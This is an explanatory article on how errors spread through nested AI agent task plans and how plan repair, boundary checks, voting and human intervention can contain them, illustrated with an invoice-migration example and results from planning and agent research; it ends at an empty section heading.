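# Containing errors and allowing human intervention in nested AI agent task plans

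## Nested task plans and how errors spread in them

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email, and choosing each new action based on what the last one returned. In most current agents, a language model chooses the actions. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes such an agent from its harness, the surrounding software that runs the tools, stores the state and handles retries.

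Large jobs are difficult under this arrangement because the model can use only a limited amount of text, called its context, when it chooses its next step. Search results, logs and old drafts fill the context quickly. Agents therefore often work from a nested task plan, in which they split the job into subtasks and split some of those again until they reach single actions. The orchestrator is the agent that splits a task, hands out the pieces and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one subtask.

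Splitting a job this way means errors can occur where the orchestrator doesn't see them. It also creates boundaries between the pieces, where a check could stop an error or a person could step in.

### From a request to a decomposition tree

Planning by breaking tasks into smaller ones is older than language models. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace it to NOAH, a 1975 planning program. These planners break compound tasks down until only primitive tasks remain, which the system can carry out directly. Each primitive task has preconditions, facts that must hold before it can run. Human experts wrote the rules for breaking tasks down, and badly written rules could lead to plans that did not solve the problem.

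A language model decides how to break down a task while it works. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the parent agent calls a function with a written goal, and the harness starts a new copy of the model, a subagent, on that goal with a fresh context. The subagent may start subagents of its own. When the subagent finishes, it returns its output to the parent, which can store it, change it or pass it to the next subagent. The parent runs its subagents in sequence when a later subtask needs an earlier result, and in parallel otherwise.

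The record of which subtask came from which larger task forms a decomposition tree, with the original request at the root and single actions as the leaves. A branch is a subtask together with everything below it. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its invoices to a new billing system. The upper part of the tree might look like this, with one leaf shown:

- Move the invoices to the new billing system
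  - Export the records from the old system
  - Convert the records
    - Currencies
    - Tax codes
    - Dates
      - Run a script that rewrites every date
  - Import the records into the new system
  - Email reminders to customers who owe money

Commercial products differ in how deep such trees may go. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a fixed limit of five levels of subagents, according to its manual page *Create custom subagents*. A Claude Code subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, works from a task message the parent writes, and returns only a summary. OpenAI's Codex agent allows one level by default, and its manual page *Subagents* warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out, in which agents start more and more agents.

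A decomposition tree does not show which subtasks need results from other subtasks. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws these dependencies as a separate graph. To move a booking to the cheapest flight, for example, the agent needs both the current reservation and the new flight before it can change anything. In the invoice job, currencies and dates are side by side in the tree, but the currency subagent needs each invoice's date to look up the right exchange rate. Errors follow the dependencies, so they can pass between branches that look separate on the plan.

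### Errors, effects and containment

An error is a wrong step or result inside a subtask, whether or not anyone notices it. In the invoice job, the old system writes dates with the day first. The conversion script reads the month first and tries the other order only when the first number is above 12, as some common date-reading software does. It therefore reads 25/03/2026 correctly but turns 03/04/2026, which meant 3 April, into 4 March. Over a full year, the script gets 132 of the 365 dates wrong. The wrong dates are all still valid dates, so a precondition such as "every record has a valid date" would hold, and the import would run.

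An effect is a lasting change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent email or a deleted file. Containment means keeping an error and its effects inside the branch where the error arose. A cascade is an error in one subtask that causes errors in others. Containment can fail at one level of the tree and succeed at the next. If the currency subagent looks up exchange rates for the wrong days, the error has left the date branch, but correcting it before the import would keep it inside the conversion branch.

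*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents a finer vocabulary from the engineering of dependable computer systems. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a breach of what the system was supposed to deliver. Here, the script's assumption about date order is the fault, the wrong dates in the file are the error, and a reminder to a customer who owes nothing yet is the failure. Correcting an error before it leads to a failure takes little effort.

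A person intervenes in a running plan by pausing, changing, redirecting or stopping part of it. For example, an accountant who notices an odd due date in the first reminder might halt the email branch, send the date branch back for correction and let the export of older records continue. Codex users can ask it to steer or stop one running subagent.

### Three ways out of a subtask

An error can spread beyond its subtask through the results that the subagent passes on, through files or databases that several subagents share, and through effects on the outside world. These routes can also combine. Wang and colleagues outline a chain in which a false assumption stays in memory, another agent reuses it, and an action based on it changes an external system. Restarting from a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the work, cannot undo that external change.

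Errors spread most plainly through results that one agent passes to another. The date subagent reports that it has converted every record and gives the file's location. The orchestrator forwards both to the import subagent, which has never seen the old system's settings and has no reason to doubt the report. Separate contexts give some protection because, as Chen and colleagues note, when all subtasks share a history, an error in one can affect unrelated decisions. But separate contexts also leave the orchestrator with a summary and no original dates to check it against. Even a subagent's failure can be mistaken for a result. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.199 Claude Code could return the text of a server error as if it were the subagent's findings.

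Errors can also spread through shared storage, without any message between subagents. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that subagents with separate contexts still work on the same disk, web pages and server settings, and two working at once can leave these in a state they would not have produced by working one after the other. In the invoice job, the tax-code and date subagents might each load the same file, change one column and save the whole file, so that the last save erases the other subagent's change. Orchestrators often try to prevent this by giving each subagent its own files. In the mathematics project that *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes, this division was a convention that the software did not enforce.

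Stored errors also persist after their source is corrected. *MemTX* (2026), on memory shared by several agents, describes a case in which an agent summarises a bad tool result into a customer profile. The summary is still used to justify a wrong refund after someone has corrected the original result. The invoice job has the same weakness, because correcting the date file does not change the exchange rates that the currency subagent has already looked up.

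The third way an error can spread is through the company's customers. Suppose an invoice dated 3 April is due in 30 days, on 3 May, but the new system records its date as 4 March. The system will count the invoice as overdue after 3 April and email the customer a reminder. The orchestrator can restore every file it owns, but the customer will still have the email. The email can also affect the rest of the plan, because if the customer pays early or disputes the bill, a later subtask will treat that response as an ordinary fact about the account.

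### How errors compound

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step has the same chance of succeeding, regardless of what happened before. If that chance is p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a ten-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time and a hundred-step task only 36.6%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) concludes from these figures that better models alone will not make long workflows dependable. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to working time. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

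Suppose that exporting, converting and importing the invoices take 40 steps each, and that each step succeeds 99% of the time. Each subtask then succeeds 66.9% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), and all three succeed 29.9% of the time.

Now add a boundary check, a test of a subtask's result before any other subtask may use it. Let the check catch a share c of failed results, and let each caught failure lead to one retry, from a clean start and with the same chance of success as the first attempt. If s is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the subtask's chance rises to

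s + (1 − s) × c × s.

The first term covers success on the first attempt, and the second covers failures that the check catches and the retry corrects.

| Share of failures caught | One subtask succeeds | Three in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 66.9% | 29.9% |
| 50% | 78.0% | 47.4% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 89.0% | 70.6% |

When a check misses half the failures, more retries barely improve the chain's success rate. Even unlimited retries raise it only from the 47.4% in the table to 51.5%, because undetected failures don't trigger retries. If the check caught 90% of failures, unlimited retries would raise the success rate from 65.5% to 86.5%.

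The check also makes failures visible. Without one, the 33.1% of conversions that fail all go on to the import. If a check catches 90% of failures on both the first attempt and the retry, about 4.3% of conversions go on with an undetected failure, and another 8.9% stop at the boundary, where the orchestrator or a person can deal with them.

This sum leaves out that checks sometimes reject good work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds two quantities: the share f of correct results that the check rejects, and the share b of those rejected results that the needless correction then damages. Checking raises reliability only if (1 − s) × c × r is greater than s × f × b, where r is the chance that a repair works. For the 40-step subtask and the 90% check, that holds as long as f × b stays below about 30%. Applied to a single step that is right 99% of the time, the same check lowers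 reliability once f × b passes 0.9%, because there are so few errors to catch.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that one wrong step made the next roughly 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong in the software and computer-use runs it studied. Clustering can raise or lower the true figure. For a given average error rate, it leaves more runs free of errors, which helps a chain of subtasks, but it makes retries less effective, because whatever misled the first attempt is often still there for the next. *PIVOT* (2026) observes that blindly re-running an agent tends to reproduce the same errors. *GraphFlow* (2026) calculates pⁿ from a measured success rate of 97.08% per call in a clinical workflow, and adds that the real result could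 be worse because of shared outages, or better because of retries and human fallback. Accuracy may also change over a run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Ord's later conclusion that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

The catch rate depends on whether a check can detect the particular error. A check on the invoice file that counts records and looks for impossible dates would miss the swapped ones, so its catch rate for this error is zero, even if it catches others. A check that compared converted dates with those displayed in the old system would catch them. Agents are unreliable at noticing their own errors. Rahman and colleagues found that after a first mistake, agents never noticed the error in 38.5% of runs.

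Retries seldom start from a clean state. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) explains that restoring a database does not remove a false belief from a model's context. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no response fully removed the wrong state. Retries can also repeat actions that already succeeded. If the connection drops while an agent is recording an invoice, the agent cannot tell whether the entry went through, and in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), agents that simply tried again often recorded it twice. If a retry has only half the usual chance of success, the 65.5% success rate for three subtasks with a 90% check drops to 45.4%.

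### Where to stop an error

Researchers and developers disagree about where in the task tree the main defence against errors belongs. Supporters of local repair would change only the failed branch and whatever depends on it. Others would divide the work into steps so small that a test or a vote can catch each error before the next step builds on it. Supporters of reversible effects expect some errors to get through, so they want the system to be able to cancel every outside action or compensate for it, as a refund does for a payment. Advocates of human intervention want people to be able to pause, edit or redirect a branch while it runs, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often they should check. Those who favour less splitting argue that every hand-off adds work and can itself go wrong. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *MS-Eval* that unnecessary delegation only adds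 overhead.

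## Repairing only the part of the plan that failed

Supporters of local repair argue that a failure in one subtask is a poor reason to redo the others. In the invoice job, the wrong dates don't affect the export, but an orchestrator that replanned the whole job would export every record again. This wastes work, and in the model above, repeating a good 40-step export has a 33.1% chance of replacing it with a bad one.

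The idea comes from hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the rule-based method that predates language models. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) credits Fox and colleagues (2006) with showing that repairing a disrupted plan could be faster than planning again and change less of the plan. Planning researchers call a repair stable if the new plan stays close to the old one. Stability matters when people have already acted on the old plan, for example by booking staff for the day of the import.

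In *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, Bansod, Patra and colleagues point out another weakness of planning again from the middle of a job. The rules for breaking down tasks may not suit the unexpected state that a failure leaves behind, so the planner may find no plan, or one that works badly.

### How IPyHOPPER repairs a plan

An HTN planner of this kind writes out a decomposition tree and then runs the actions at its leaves in order. If something goes wrong, the tree is divided into an executed part, which holds the last action that ran and everything before it, and an unexecuted part, which holds the rest. A task is fully executed if all the actions below it have run, unexecuted if none have, and partially executed otherwise. If the invoice job stops just after the date script, with currencies and tax codes still to do, the export is fully executed, the conversion is partially executed,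 and the import and the reminders are unexecuted. A repair can rerun an action but can't remove one from the executed part.

Zaidins, Roberts and Nau, in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, describe a repair program called IPyHOPPER. It works as follows:

1. Find the failed action in the tree and go to its parent, the task that the action was part of.
2. Remove the parent's decomposition and look for a different one that works from the current state.
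3. If there is none, go up one level and try again there.
4. Simulate the rest of the plan, action by action, starting from the repair.
5. If a later action would fail, repair its parent in the same way and continue the simulation from there.
6. Stop when the simulation reaches the end of the plan. If the search has backed up to the root and has nothing left to try, report that no repair exists.

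The worked example is a plan of twelve actions. The seventh fails, and the eleventh needs something that the seventh was meant to produce. An older program, IPyHOP, discards the failed action's parent task and everything planned after it, which removes nine nodes from the tree. IPyHOPPER replaces only the parent task's decomposition, with two new actions, and then simulates the rest of the plan. Actions eight, nine and ten still work, so it keeps them. The new actions don't supply what action eleven needs, so IPyHOPPER repairs that part too.

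The alternatives in step 2 come from the planner's rules, which often give several methods for doing the same task. *Addendum to "HTN Acting"* (de Silva, 2018) formally describes how an agent can switch between these methods while it acts. For each task in progress, the agent keeps a list of the methods it has not yet tried, and when one method is blocked, it replaces that method's steps with those of another.

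IPyHOPPER doesn't require a list of which actions depend on which, because the simulation exposes broken dependencies. The quality of the repair therefore depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator modelled the date script as producing a valid date for every record, the faulty invoice plan would pass from start to finish.

Zaidins and colleagues tested IPyHOPPER with random errors on three standard sets of planning problems, where it used 34% to 41% less processor time than IPyHOP. In a search-and-rescue simulation that includes states with no way back, IPyHOP reached such a state at least once in 82 of 9,588 solvable set-ups, and IPyHOPPER never did. However, on a course for underwater robots, IPyHOPPER's plans were less efficient to carry out than IPyHOP's on every problem, perhaps because most tasks on that course are optional.

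### Three meanings of "repair"

SHOPFixer, a repair program from 2020, records dependencies in advance by linking each fact that an action needs to the action that makes it true. When something unexpected happens, it follows these links to the task whose preconditions no longer hold, keeps the actions that have already run, and plans again from the larger task that contains it. If this fails, SHOPFixer can jump back to a relevant earlier decision, while IPyHOPPER retries its decisions one by one, starting with the most recent.

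IPyHOPPER checks only the conditions for single actions, while SHOPFixer also checks those for larger tasks. Suppose the rule for reminding a customer applies only if the customer owes money, while the action of sending an email needs only an address. If a repair means the customer no longer owes money, IPyHOPPER would keep the planned email because the address is still there. SHOPFixer would detect that the rule no longer applies. Zaidins and colleagues prove that IPyHOPPER can produce every repair that SHOPFixer can, as well as some that SHOPFixer cannot.

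Höller, Bercher and colleagues, in *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation*, treat repair as a new planning problem, a method the 2025 comparison calls Rewrite. The method changes the description of the last action executed so that its expected effects include the unexpected change. It then uses an ordinary planner to find a complete plan that begins with exactly the actions that have already run, though the rest can differ from the old plan.

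Requiring the whole repaired plan to follow the planning rules excludes some obvious repairs. In one test, a satellite calibrates an instrument, points it at a target and then loses the calibration. The rules allow a calibration only if an observation follows it, so no valid plan contains two calibrations in a row, and Rewrite reports that the problem has no solution. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer treat the preparation as a failed task and calibrate again. Language-model agents usually do the same when they retry a subtask.

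Zaidins and colleagues ran all three programs on 70 problems, 50 times each, with one random disturbance per run and a five-minute limit. On the satellite problems, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired every plan, and Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%. On the last and nominally largest planetary rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired every plan and IPyHOPPER repaired only 36%. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures on the rover problems were timeouts. On the factory-scheduling problems, SHOPFixer and Rewrite repaired every plan, while IPyHOPPER repaired 72% on one of the larger problems.

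IPyHOPPER was often the fastest on small problems because it prepares nothing in advance. Rewrite was usually the slowest, although its designers had not yet tuned it for speed and the comparison used a new implementation. The results suggest recording dependencies, as SHOPFixer does, for long agent tasks. The records take effort to build and add little on a small plan, but they narrow the search when the plan is large.

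### When a repair stays local

A repair stays local only if the repaired branch still produces what later subtasks need. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this preserving the interface in *Atomic Task Graph*. The new steps must accept the same inputs from outside the branch as the old ones and produce an output that the rest of the plan can use. For instance, the repaired date branch must still write a file with the columns and date format that the import requires.

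A matching format is not enough, because the faulty script also produced one. Any subtask that has already used the old dates must run again on the new ones. How much this involves depends on when someone finds the error:

| Subtask | Error found before the import | Error found after the first reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Stands | Stands |
| Dates | Convert again from the exported records | Convert again from the exported records |
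| Currencies | Look up new rates for foreign-currency invoices whose dates changed | The same |
| Tax codes | Stand, unless a tax rate changed during the year | The same |
| Import | Goes ahead as planned | Correct every record whose date or amount changed |
| Reminders | Go ahead as planned | Cancel unsent reminders that are wrong, and deal with those already sent |

If the invoices are spread evenly over the year, about 36% of the dates change (132 of 365), so most exchange rates can stay as they are. Dependencies need to be recorded, including those that only matter occasionally. Tax codes don't depend on the date in most years, but they do after a change in the tax rate, and an orchestrator that treated them as independent would leave some of them wrong.

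A repair made before the import affects only the conversion branch. Once the first reminders have gone out, the repair affects three of the four main branches, and the emails already sent must be compensated for, for example by sending the customer a correction.

### Stopping a subtask that is still running

The currency subagent may still be looking up rates when the date error is found. The orchestrator can let it finish or stop it at once. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, proved a theorem about this choice. The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, models of decision-making in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The paper adds options, courses of action that last several steps, each with its own rule for when to end. A subtask is an example.

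Let μ be the agent's rule for choosing options. V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect in state s if it chooses a new option by μ, with later rewards counting for less. Q(h, o) is the total it can expect if it continues with its current option o, given the history h that led to s. Now let the agent stop an option early at points where

Q(h, o) < V(s),

and choose a new one by μ. The theorem states that the agent's expected reward is then at least as high as before in every state. It is strictly higher in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching such a stop.

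Each interruption replaces a lower expected value with a higher one, and the freedom to interrupt again later can only help. The inequality does not include work already done, so if the currency subagent has completed 30 of its 40 steps, those 30 are no reason to continue. Finishing would take ten more steps, some of them to look up rates again. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the method to agents that maximise their average reward per step over the long run.

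The theorem assumes both values are exact, but a language-model orchestrator has only rough estimates. If it underestimates the value of continuing, it will abandon good work, possibly repeatedly. The values must also account for the drawbacks of stopping, such as having to clean up a half-written file.

### Local repair for language-model agents

HTN planners start with written rules, and usually with a description of what each action requires and changes. Agents built on language models often have neither, so designers who want local repair must get that information some other way and then decide how much of the plan each repair may change.

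*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Task-Decoupled Planning, a system that limits the information each part of the agent receives. A supervisor divides the task into a graph of subtasks and their dependencies. A planner and an executor then work on one subtask at a time. They receive its description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and the record of their own steps so far, but never the full history. If an observation contradicts the plan, they revise only that subtask's plan.

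In one example, an agent planning a trip finds no return flight from Peoria on the right day. It looks for other transport without changing the hotel search. After each batch of subtasks, the supervisor checks whether the results still fit the graph and rewrites the descriptions of later subtasks if they don't.

Atomic Task Graph uses the plan's history to determine what to repair. It saves a copy of the graph each time it breaks down a task. When several steps fail, it looks for their lowest common ancestor, the smallest earlier task from which they all came. If the date and currency steps had both failed, this would be "Convert the records". The system then repairs the failed steps and whatever their output affected, and freezes everything else.

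*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a household-robot planner that rewrites even less. The planner divides a task into two to five subgoals and keeps their boundaries fixed while it runs. After a failure, it works out the current state from the completed steps and asks the model to rewrite only the remaining steps of the failed subgoal. About 250 lines of ordinary code then check the preconditions of the new steps. Unlike IPyHOPPER, SAGE does not simulate the later subgoals before accepting the repair, so if the repair has broken one of them, the agent finds out only when it reaches that subgoal.

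GraSP, a system from Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, restricts the kind of change. It arranges reusable skills in a graph, checks conditions before and after each one, and repairs failures with five operations:

| Operation | What it does | Example in the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Rebind | Changes the inputs to the failed step | Run the date script with the day-first setting |
| Insert a prerequisite | Adds missing earlier steps | Read the old system's date settings first |
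| Substitute | Uses another skill that supplies everything later steps need | Use a different date converter |
| Rewire | Changes dependencies near the failure | Make the currency lookup wait for the dates |
| Bypass | Skips a step if later steps already have what they need | Skip the conversion if the dates are already in the new format |

GraSP chooses which repair operation to try first based on the type of failure. For example, it adds a prerequisite if a precondition is missing and rebinds an input if the input is wrong. It limits each repair to a small neighbourhood of the failed step, which in household tasks was four or five steps regardless of the plan's length. This limits the size of the repair, but damage can spread further. If a local repair fails, GraSP replans the whole task or falls back to choosing one action at a time.

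### Effects on success rates

The most direct evidence comes from Xia and colleagues, who removed local repair from a system and left the rest in place. They tested the effect using DeepSeek V3.2 on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments.

| Version of GraSP | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| With local repair | 80.6 | 84.9 |
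| Without local repair | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| With full replanning in its place | 77.4 | 81.8 |

Replanning the whole task scored lower than removing local repair. Xia and colleagues explain that replanning discards finished work and uses steps to return to a state the agent had already reached. The gaps are small, though. The full system's scores had a standard deviation of about one point between runs, and the significance tests did not cover these comparisons. The difference was larger for failures caused by a missing precondition. GraSP's repair operations recovered 84.2% of these, while full replanning recovered 61.8%.

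Atomic Task Graph gained more from repair. With the small open model Mistral-7B, it scored 55.7 on ALFWorld, and removing repair lowered its score by 7.7 points. The best competing method scored 23.7, so most of the 32-point lead came from other parts of the system, such as the explicit dependencies and a check of the plan before it runs.

Task-Decoupled Planning did clearly better than Plan-and-Act, which revises one overall plan after each setback, scoring 56.2 to 45.4 on ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2. But ReAct, a simple method that chooses one action at a time from a single growing history, scored 58.3. With GPT-4o, Task-Decoupled Planning beat ReAct by 53.2 to 50.6. In these tests, keeping repairs local worked better than revising the whole plan, but not consistently better than working without an overall plan.

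Local methods have more trouble with requirements that span several subtasks. On TravelPlanner, where a trip must satisfy every constraint, Task-Decoupled Planning produced a fully acceptable plan in 0.8% of cases with one model and in none with the other. No competing method exceeded 2.5%. When the whole trip shares one budget, for example, an agent that replaces a flight with a hire car may solve the transport problem but leave too little money for the hotel chosen in another subtask.

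GraSP also runs in a commercial system with more than 10,000 daily users. Xia and colleagues sampled 387 live cases and compared GraSP with an agent that had the same skills but no graph. The success rate rose from 79.8% to 94.7% on data queries and from 65.1% to 75.3% on content moderation. Most of the gain came from fewer steps in the wrong order and fewer unchecked intermediate results. The rate of choosing the wrong skill barely changed, from 3.9% without the graph to 3.4% with it.

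### Savings and overheads

Bui and colleagues tested how efficiently SAGE recovers by causing one failure in the middle of each task. Every method recovered every time, but SAGE needed an average of 1.18 model calls to do so, against 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that replanned more. On tasks with several goals, those methods needed up to 3.3 times as many calls as SAGE. This advantage applies only after a failure. Over a whole task, SAGE used about seven times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as a planner that writes its plan in a single call.

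*Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to organise the same work. One put everything in a single prompt. Another used a fixed sequence of subtasks and, after a failure, reran the failed subtask and all later ones. The third, the runtime-structured version, checked each result before passing it on and retried only the failed subtask. The table gives average token counts for finding the cause of a fault in a server system, with a simulated failure in the third of five subtasks.

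| Arrangement | Normal run | One retry |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 904 | 904 |
| Fixed sequence | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Runtime-structured | 2,716 | 436 |

Splitting the work increased the resources needed for retries in the fixed sequence but reduced them in the version structured at runtime. This reduction depends on catching the failure before later subtasks use the result. Here the failure was a missing field in a data file, which a simple check can catch.

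In a normal run, the runtime-structured version uses 1,812 more tokens than the single prompt. It saves 468 per retry, so it uses fewer tokens overall only with about four retries in every run. Compared with the fixed sequence, it uses fewer tokens once roughly one run in seven needs a retry. Natural failures were rarer than either threshold. Asthana and colleagues recorded 2 failed format checks in 100 subtasks on this workload and none in 40 on a code-debugging workload.

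In the debugging workload, a retry used 460 tokens in the runtime-structured version and 933 in the fixed sequence. The fixed sequence used more partly because it validated the new fix, which the runtime-structured version did not do. Skipping this check saves tokens but can let a second bad fix through.

Task-Decoupled Planning avoided much of this overhead by keeping each context short. It produced about 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on facts from several Wikipedia pages, and 70% to 75% fewer on ScienceWorld.

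### Replanning, repairing and editing travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared three approaches on the same travel plans. Each test began with an itinerary that a traveller had accepted, then made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Of the 500 cases with one disruption, 125 had no valid repair, so the right answer was to report that none existed. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all had a solution.

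Full replanning used a language model to extract the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. IPyHOPPER repaired the decomposition tree without using a language model. In the editing approach, a language model added, replaced or deleted items directly. The table shows the best-scoring language model for each approach that used one. "Kept" is the share of original bookings and activities that remained after successful repairs.

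| Approach | One disruption: solved | Kept | Several disruptions: solved | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Direct editing | 88.6% | 92% | 75.5% | 87% |

With one disruption, IPyHOPPER solved one fewer case than full replanning but averaged only one edit, compared with 6.6 for replanning. This is strong evidence for repair when people care about keeping what they have already booked. Some of the difference comes from the test design, because the replanner was not instructed to stay close to the old itinerary and would probably have kept more of it if it had been.

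With several disruptions, full replanning solved more cases. IPyHOPPER usually finished in about two seconds, but 12 of the 200 cases reached its five-minute limit. The editing approach made small changes but used 19,000 to 25,000 tokens per case for a single disruption, while the replanner used at most 1,400. Yuan and colleagues caution that the three systems also differed in their search limits and in the feedback they received, so the results can't show the effect of repair scope alone.

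### Finding the step that failed

Several of the clearest results for local repair come from tests in which the failure was already identified. The travel agents received a list of what had become unavailable, and SAGE's test caused a failure at a known step. In real work, the agent may see only that the final result is wrong. It must then find the faulty step, a task researchers call failure attribution, before it can repair the right branch.

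A step often fails because of an earlier step. *SDA-PLANNER* (Shen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that fails to pick up a tomato at step 7 because it has been holding a pan since step 3. Retrying step 7 can't help. The system stores what each action needs and what it changes. When an action fails, the system identifies the unmet condition, here an empty hand, and searches backwards for the most recent step that made this condition false, which is step 3. It then rebuilds steps 2 to 8, which cover fetching the pan and handling the tomato.

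This works when the error breaks a condition that someone has written down. The swapped invoice dates break no such condition, so the first visible sign may be a customer's complaint. An agent working backwards from the complaint would have to consider the reminder, the import, the payment terms and the dates, each of which looks reasonable on its own.

In 2025, language models had difficulty finding the step that caused a task to fail. The Who and When benchmark, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each record, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are an early baseline and weak evidence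 of what current models can do.

Systems built in 2026 make the search easier by recording more. GraSP logs the failed step, the unmet condition and the repair it tried, so engineers know where to start looking. Atomic Task Graph checks for faults before it acts. With Mistral-7B, this check flagged 19% to 27% of plans as risky, depending on the benchmark, and in most settings more than 74% of the warnings were correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures remain hard to locate when observations are unreliable or the cause lies many steps back.

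Local repair can be worth trying even when attribution is imperfect. Suppose redoing one invoice subtask takes 40 steps, redoing all three takes 120, and either repair works if it includes the faulty subtask. Suppose also that a check reliably shows whether the repair worked. An orchestrator that first redoes the subtask it thinks is most likely at fault, and redoes all three only if the check fails, uses an average of 40 + (1 − a) × 120 steps, where a is the chance that its guess is right. This is less than 120 whenever a is above one third. If a is 53.5%, the average is about 96 steps, 20% fewer than redoing all three from the start.

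The calculation also shows why repairing a whole branch can be better than repairing one step. The orchestrator only has to find the branch that contains the fault, and even the 2025 methods were much better at identifying the agent at fault than the exact step. But the saving disappears without the reliable check, because a wrong guess then leaves the original error in place and changes a sound branch.

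## Splitting work into very small steps and checking each one

Local repair begins after an error has entered the plan, and it works well only if the orchestrator finds the right branch. Another approach tries to stop each error at the step where it arises. It splits the work into pieces small enough for several copies of a model to answer each one separately. The harness passes on only the answer that wins a vote, so every step has its own boundary check.

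### Reliability amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the basic problem in 2016, when he wanted to build a strong agent from many calls to a weaker one. An agent that receives a hard question asks copies of itself smaller questions, and those copies may ask further copies. Each answer builds on the answers below it, so one bad answer anywhere in the tree can spoil the final answer, and the risk compounds as it does over a chain of steps. If an agent relies on ten answers, each of those relies on ten more, and each answer is bad 1% of the time, there is a 66.9% chance that at least one of the 110 answers is bad.

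Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, replaces each agent with a committee of three copies. The copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and each marks the proposals it approves of. The proposal with the most approvals wins. If each copy is bad with probability ε, the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% when ε is 1%. When only one copy is bad, the scheme helps as long as the two good copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance. Christiano mainly meant copies that work against their user, but the arithmetic also applies to ordinary mistakes.

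Voting on each answer is more reliable than voting once at the end of a task. Suppose a task needs ten answers, each call has an independent 1% chance of getting its answer wrong, and a vote fails whenever at least two of the three copies are wrong. Voting on each answer separately leaves a 0.3% chance that any of the ten is wrong. Running the whole task three times and voting once at the end takes the same 30 calls but fails 2.6% of the time, because each run has ten chances to go wrong before the vote.

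This model assumes that each copy fails at random, with the same probability on every question. In practice, some questions are much harder than others. If each copy gets a particular question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 64.8% of the time, so voting increases the error rate. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem, called security amplification.

Voting also needs a way for copies with different good answers to agree on one. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't push the error rate below 1%. Plans with several steps are harder still. Three copies may each have a sound plan, but if the group takes one copy's first step and that copy then fails, the other two may not know how to continue. The copies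 would need to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out.

### Factored cognition

In a 2018 talk, the nonprofit Ought described factored cognition, a project to find out how much thinking people can divide up in this way. Each participant sees one question in an isolated workspace, can pass smaller questions to other participants, and has perhaps 15 minutes. The short limit keeps anyone from building up knowledge that participants elsewhere in the tree can't see. Participants share books and other large objects as pointers, which are links they open only where needed.

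Any computer algorithm can run on such a tree, but it is an open question whether people who each see only a small piece can devise the right one. Ought expected the most trouble with problems that people solve by learning new concepts over a long period. For example, a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook can do an exercise by drawing on all the earlier ones, but a newcomer with 15 minutes lacks that background.

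EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried a simple version with the early language model GPT-3. Writing out each step raised accuracy from 15.4% to 66.4% on arithmetic with one level of nesting, and from 1.6% to 17.2% with three levels. A single wrong step often spoiled an otherwise correct calculation. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, but the pattern follows from how errors compound. Splitting a task makes each step easier but doesn't stop the remaining errors from affecting later steps.

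### How MAKER works

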